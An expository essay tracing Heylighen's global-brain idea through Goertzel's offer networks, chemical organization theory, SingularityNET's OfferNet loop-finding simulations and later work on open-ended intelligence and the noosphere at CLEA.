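In *Return to Eden*, Heylighen (2013) argued that superhuman intelligence will be distributed across all the people and artifacts that the Internet connects. Many other writers expect a technological singularity, an explosion in intelligence driven by technology, to start in a single AI system. Heylighen gave the global brain practical versions of four divine attributes. It would know whatever people need to solve their problems, be available anywhere at any time, supply any product or service at almost no cost, and aim at the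 greatest happiness for the greatest number. He expected this within a few decades and likened the result to the Garden of Eden.

The essay also lists dangers along the way. In a tightly connected world, one failure could set off many others. People could lose touch with reality because of "psychological parasites" or lose their abilities through a passive way of life, and rapid change could provoke a conservative backlash. The proposed precautions include a "global immune system". In *Francis Heylighen*, the abstract of a later talk, Heylighen still called the scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offered it as a counterweight to gloomy predictions, including those about superintelligent robots.

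Like the model, the essay describes a network that tackles challenges, but Heylighen bases his forecast on extrapolation from current trends, technologies and evolutionary mechanisms. The model could hardly have supported that forecast. Its agents exchange lists of numbers with no dates or prices attached, so a rising total in the simulation is no guide to the next few decades. The model might have helped with the danger of cascading failures. It can represent a cascade as a problem that grows as it travels, say from −1 to −2 to −4, using a processing matrix that doubles its input.

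### Offers and needs

The book that included Heylighen's essay also had a chapter by Goertzel on offer networks, a way to run an economy without money. Simple barter works only when two people each want what the other has. Suppose a pianist wants bread, a baker wants firewood and a woodcutter wants piano lessons. No two of them can trade, but a three-way trade would give each of them what they want. As Heylighen explains, Goertzel proposed writing every such wish as a rule, A → B, meaning that someone will give B in return for A. Software can then search many thousands of these rules for loops like the one in this example.

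Heylighen developed the idea in two papers. *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* appeared in a journal in January 2017, a month after *The offer network protocol* came out online. The first explains the matching with a party whose host wants live piano music. The system knows the rule

pianist + piano + playing → live piano music

and works backwards from the result, so one request becomes a search for a pianist and a piano. Some conditions are "hard", because nobody can play without a piano. Others are "soft", such as how well the pianist plays and how far away they live. The system finds a pianist two blocks from the party and mentions the free food and the friends who will be there. A guest has a piano to lend, but it needs a truck. Another guest has a truck and will drive it if someone helps with the loading. Once a volunteer comes forward, no request remains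 open.

The party is an easy case because nearly everyone involved is attending and has a reason to help. Heylighen admitted that exact matches between strangers would be very hard to find without money, and called the offer network at present "little more than a promising idea". The network would also need an unambiguous vocabulary for anything that anyone on Earth might offer or want. To make matching easier, Heylighen borrowed from gift economies. People would offer some things unconditionally, and those who gave a lot would gain reputation and have their own requests met more readily. Waste would also count as an unconditional offer. For example, a winemaker's leftover grape seeds could go to someone who presses them for oil.

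### The mathematics of a self-sustaining exchange

The protocol paper formally defines agents, offers, needs and the "reactions" that connect them. Its matching algorithms look for self-sustaining subnetworks, whose agents together produce every resource they consume. This resembles chemical organization theory, which Peter Dittrich and Pietro Speroni di Fenizio published in 2007. Heylighen had already cited that theory in the first offer-network paper.

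Heylighen, Beigi and Veloz (2024), in *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems*, describe an "organization" as a set of resources and reactions with two properties. It is closed, which means that its reactions add no new kinds of resource, and it is self-maintaining, which means that it loses none of those it has. The following three reactions, with illustrative numbers, form an organization:

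1 axe repair → 2 logs (the woodcutter)

1 log → 1 loaf (the baker)

2 loaves → 1 axe repair (the smith)

The set is closed because nobody makes anything except logs, loaves and repairs. To check that it maintains itself, one looks for a rate at which each reaction can run without any resource declining. If S is a matrix with a row for each resource and a column for each reaction, and v is the list of rates, the condition is

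S v ≥ 0, with every rate in v above zero

Here the woodcutter and the smith can each work once a day, and the baker can work twice. The baker uses both logs and the smith eats both loaves, so everything balances.

If a repaired axe yields only one log, every resource still has a producer and a consumer, so a program that checked only for loops would accept the arrangement. But one repair requires two loaves, two loaves require two logs, and two logs now require two repairs. The number of repairs needed doubles with every round, and no positive rates satisfy the condition. A workable protocol therefore has to check quantities as well as connections.

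The condition also permits waste. If the baker's oven produces ash that nobody wants, the ash piles up, but the set is still closed and self-maintaining. Heylighen took the theory to show that full recycling is feasible, but that requires the stricter condition S v = 0, under which someone would have to use all the ash.

### What the offer network kept from 2012

| | 2012 model | Offer network |
|---|---|---|
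| Positive challenge | Opportunity | Offer |
| Negative challenge | Problem | Demand or need |
| Skill | Processing matrix | Condition-action rule |
| Route | Chance, weighted by link strength | Search through a database of rules |
| Success | Total benefit | Needs met, ideally in a self-sustaining loop |
| Purpose | Simulate a global brain | Coordinate real exchanges |

Learning remained after the change, but in a modified form. Each condition-action rule can have a strength between 0 and 1, which rises when the rule succeeds.

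The 2012 model's measure of success, total benefit, did not last, and Heylighen's argument against money helps explain why it shouldn't have. He argued that a single number can't express value, because things differ in many respects and people often can't rank them. Total benefit is also a single number, so it has the same weakness.

The role of challenge propagation also changed. In 2012 it was the source of the network's intelligence. In the offer-network paper, Heylighen associates passing challenges from person to person with traditional societies and calls it "slow, laborious, and unreliable". Software is supposed to shorten the process by searching a public database. This is more practical, but it weakens the original claim that good routes can form when every agent sees only its neighbours.

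### OfferNet

The most developed implementation appears to be OfferNet, open-source software from SingularityNET, a project led by Goertzel for a decentralised marketplace of AI services. SingularityNET's *Offer Network* (2018) describes OfferNet as continuing work discussed at a 2015 VUB workshop.

Agents in OfferNet know some of the other agents and propose to give one item in return for another. According to SingularityNET's *Decentralized computing in OfferNet(s)*, an item is a number between 0 and 1. The similarity of two items is 1 minus the difference between them, so items of 0.50 and 0.56 have a similarity of 0.94. If the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold, the program links the items as possible substitutes. It then looks for loops of exchange.

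For SingularityNET's *Experiment #1*, the researchers hid a chain of matching items among the agents and added one agent whose offer and demand closed the chain into a loop. They then searched for the loop with a centralised program, which compared every item with every other, and with a decentralised version, in which each agent searched only among agents within a set number of steps. They analysed 1,554 simulations, and the networks in their timing comparison had 50 to 800 agents.

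The decentralised search depended heavily on how the agents were connected. In random networks, searches of 5 or 10 steps didn't reach every agent and often missed the loop, and even 30 steps didn't guarantee finding it. The researchers also used "small-world" networks, in which a short path, here at most about 10 steps, connects any two agents. A search as deep as the longest of these paths always found the loop. Local search can therefore work well, but only if the network already has short paths or somebody creates them.

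Decentralised search was slightly faster in networks with few links and slower in those with more than about a million. The timing adds up the work of all agents, which could in practice search at the same time, so it overstates how long a user would wait. SingularityNET nevertheless concluded that centralised search would be impractical for the networks of millions of nodes it had in mind. This is plausible, because comparing a thousand items with one another takes 499,500 comparisons and comparing a million takes about 500 billion. But it is an extrapolation, and centralised search was faster in the largest networks tested. Size was already a practical problem in the simulations, since a series with 800 agents crashed after 23 of them, according to SingularityNET's *Experiment 3*.

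The program found loops but did not carry out exchanges. SingularityNET had not yet run a planned second experiment, in which searches would build on the traces of earlier ones. This is OfferNet's closest equivalent to link learning. In the first offer-network paper, Heylighen had also announced small local trials in which people would enter real offers and demands, but no results seem to have appeared.

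### Agents without fixed needs

SingularityNET's documentation also describes OfferNet as a way to study "open-ended intelligence", an idea from Weinbaum and Veitas. The two had moved away from the 2012 model while still at the Global Brain Institute. *Cognitive Development of the Web* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) defines intelligence as a progressive process of making sense of oneself, others and the world. In the 2012 model, an agent has its needs and skills before it interacts with other agents. Veitas and Weinbaum instead follow the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who held that an individual and its surroundings take shape together. On this view, an agent's boundaries and goals result from interaction, so they can't be fixed in advance in the model.

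Veitas and Weinbaum kept several parts of the older model. Their cognitive agent selects the events that matter to it, much as an agent in the 2012 model picks a challenge from its queue, and then selects an action. Success strengthens the association between the event and the action. A thermostat qualifies as a rudimentary cognitive agent because its response depends on its own state as well as on the temperature, while a pocket calculator doesn't, since its display depends only on the buttons pressed. Veitas and Weinbaum also expected coalitions of agents with different perspectives to cope with more of their environment than any member could alone. These coalitions resemble the "synergetic assemblies" that Heylighen had hoped to find in the simulation.

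Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, contrasted open-ended intelligence with the view of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treat an intelligent system as maximising a reward. In Weinbaum and Veitas's view, the system keeps reorganising itself and may outgrow its original goals. The 2012 model is closer to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view, because its agents gain by approaching fixed needs and its programmers look for an increase in the total gain. Open-ended intelligence has no such total, which avoids the problem of adding up different people's needs but also removes the one number that could have shown the theory failing.

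*Living Cognitive Society* (2016), another paper by Veitas and Weinbaum, applies these ideas to society and the Internet. It leaves for future research how to govern such a society without a centre.

### From vectors to reactions

Heylighen meanwhile applied challenge propagation to philosophy. In *Mind outside Brain*, Heylighen and Beigi ask how thinking can extend beyond one person's head. They reject the division between mind and matter and treat both as aspects of a single network of processes. They also adopt the "intentional stance", explaining a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. This lets them count even a chemical catalyst as an agent, because it turns one set of substances into another and remains available for the next reaction. The office workers who passed along the client's request are agents in the same sense.

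Here challenge propagation is used, without vectors or matrices, to explain how a group can think. The account covers far more than the 2012 model, from molecules to offices, but it predicts less because it gives no way to calculate which route a request will take.

*Relational agency* (2022) still includes challenges, agents and condition-action rules among its basic concepts, but it adds reaction networks and takes its examples from ecosystems, genes and cells. Busseniers, who had programmed the Matlab prototype, also worked on this newer approach. In *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks*, Heylighen and Busseniers use chemical organizations to describe systems that continually regenerate themselves, as living cells do. In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen try to show how systems with goals could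 arise from chemical reactions.

The last of these papers addresses the origin of needs, which the 2012 model left to the programmer. If goals can emerge from a network that maintains itself, at least some needs no longer have to come from outside. So far this applies best to the need to stay in existence, and much less to specific wants such as live piano music at a party.

Vidal's research has gone in another direction. In February 2025 Vidal gave a seminar on "stellivores", hypothetical living things that feed on stars.

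### The institute and the model today

CLEA's page on the global brain describes the creation of the institute as a past achievement, and the most recent publication it lists is a 2020 book by Cadell Last. There seems to be no announcement that the institute has closed, but its former members now run most of their activities under CLEA's name.

Heylighen is now CLEA's research director. In his profile on the centre's site, *Francis Heylighen*, he still names the global brain as a main idea but also calls it the "noosphere", an older term for a sphere of thought around the Earth. According to CLEA's *human energy project*, the centre is helping to develop a scientific theory of the noosphere that builds on its global-brain research, with money from the Kacyra Family Foundation. CLEA's *All events (since 2021)* lists a Noosphere Lab, a one-day public experiment in collective thinking, on 26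 June 2026.

The brain metaphor has outlasted the attempt to replace it with equations. The summary of *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), a conversation between Heylighen and the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, describes humans as possible neurons in a planetary brain.

Heylighen's recent public work on AI doesn't appear to use the model. In March 2025 he gave a CLEA seminar on what generative AI "wants". The announcement covers whether AI models have goals or values, and if so which, as well as worries about manipulation and about AI controlling people. The 2012 model can accommodate such questions because it gives need vectors to devices as well as people, but the announcement mentions neither the model nor challenge propagation.

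The protocol paper has been cited for longer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 paper on AI alignment, sentience and existential risk, cites *The offer network protocol*, along with a 2013 chapter by Heylighen on the global brain and his 2026 Substack post "Can Chatbots suffer?"
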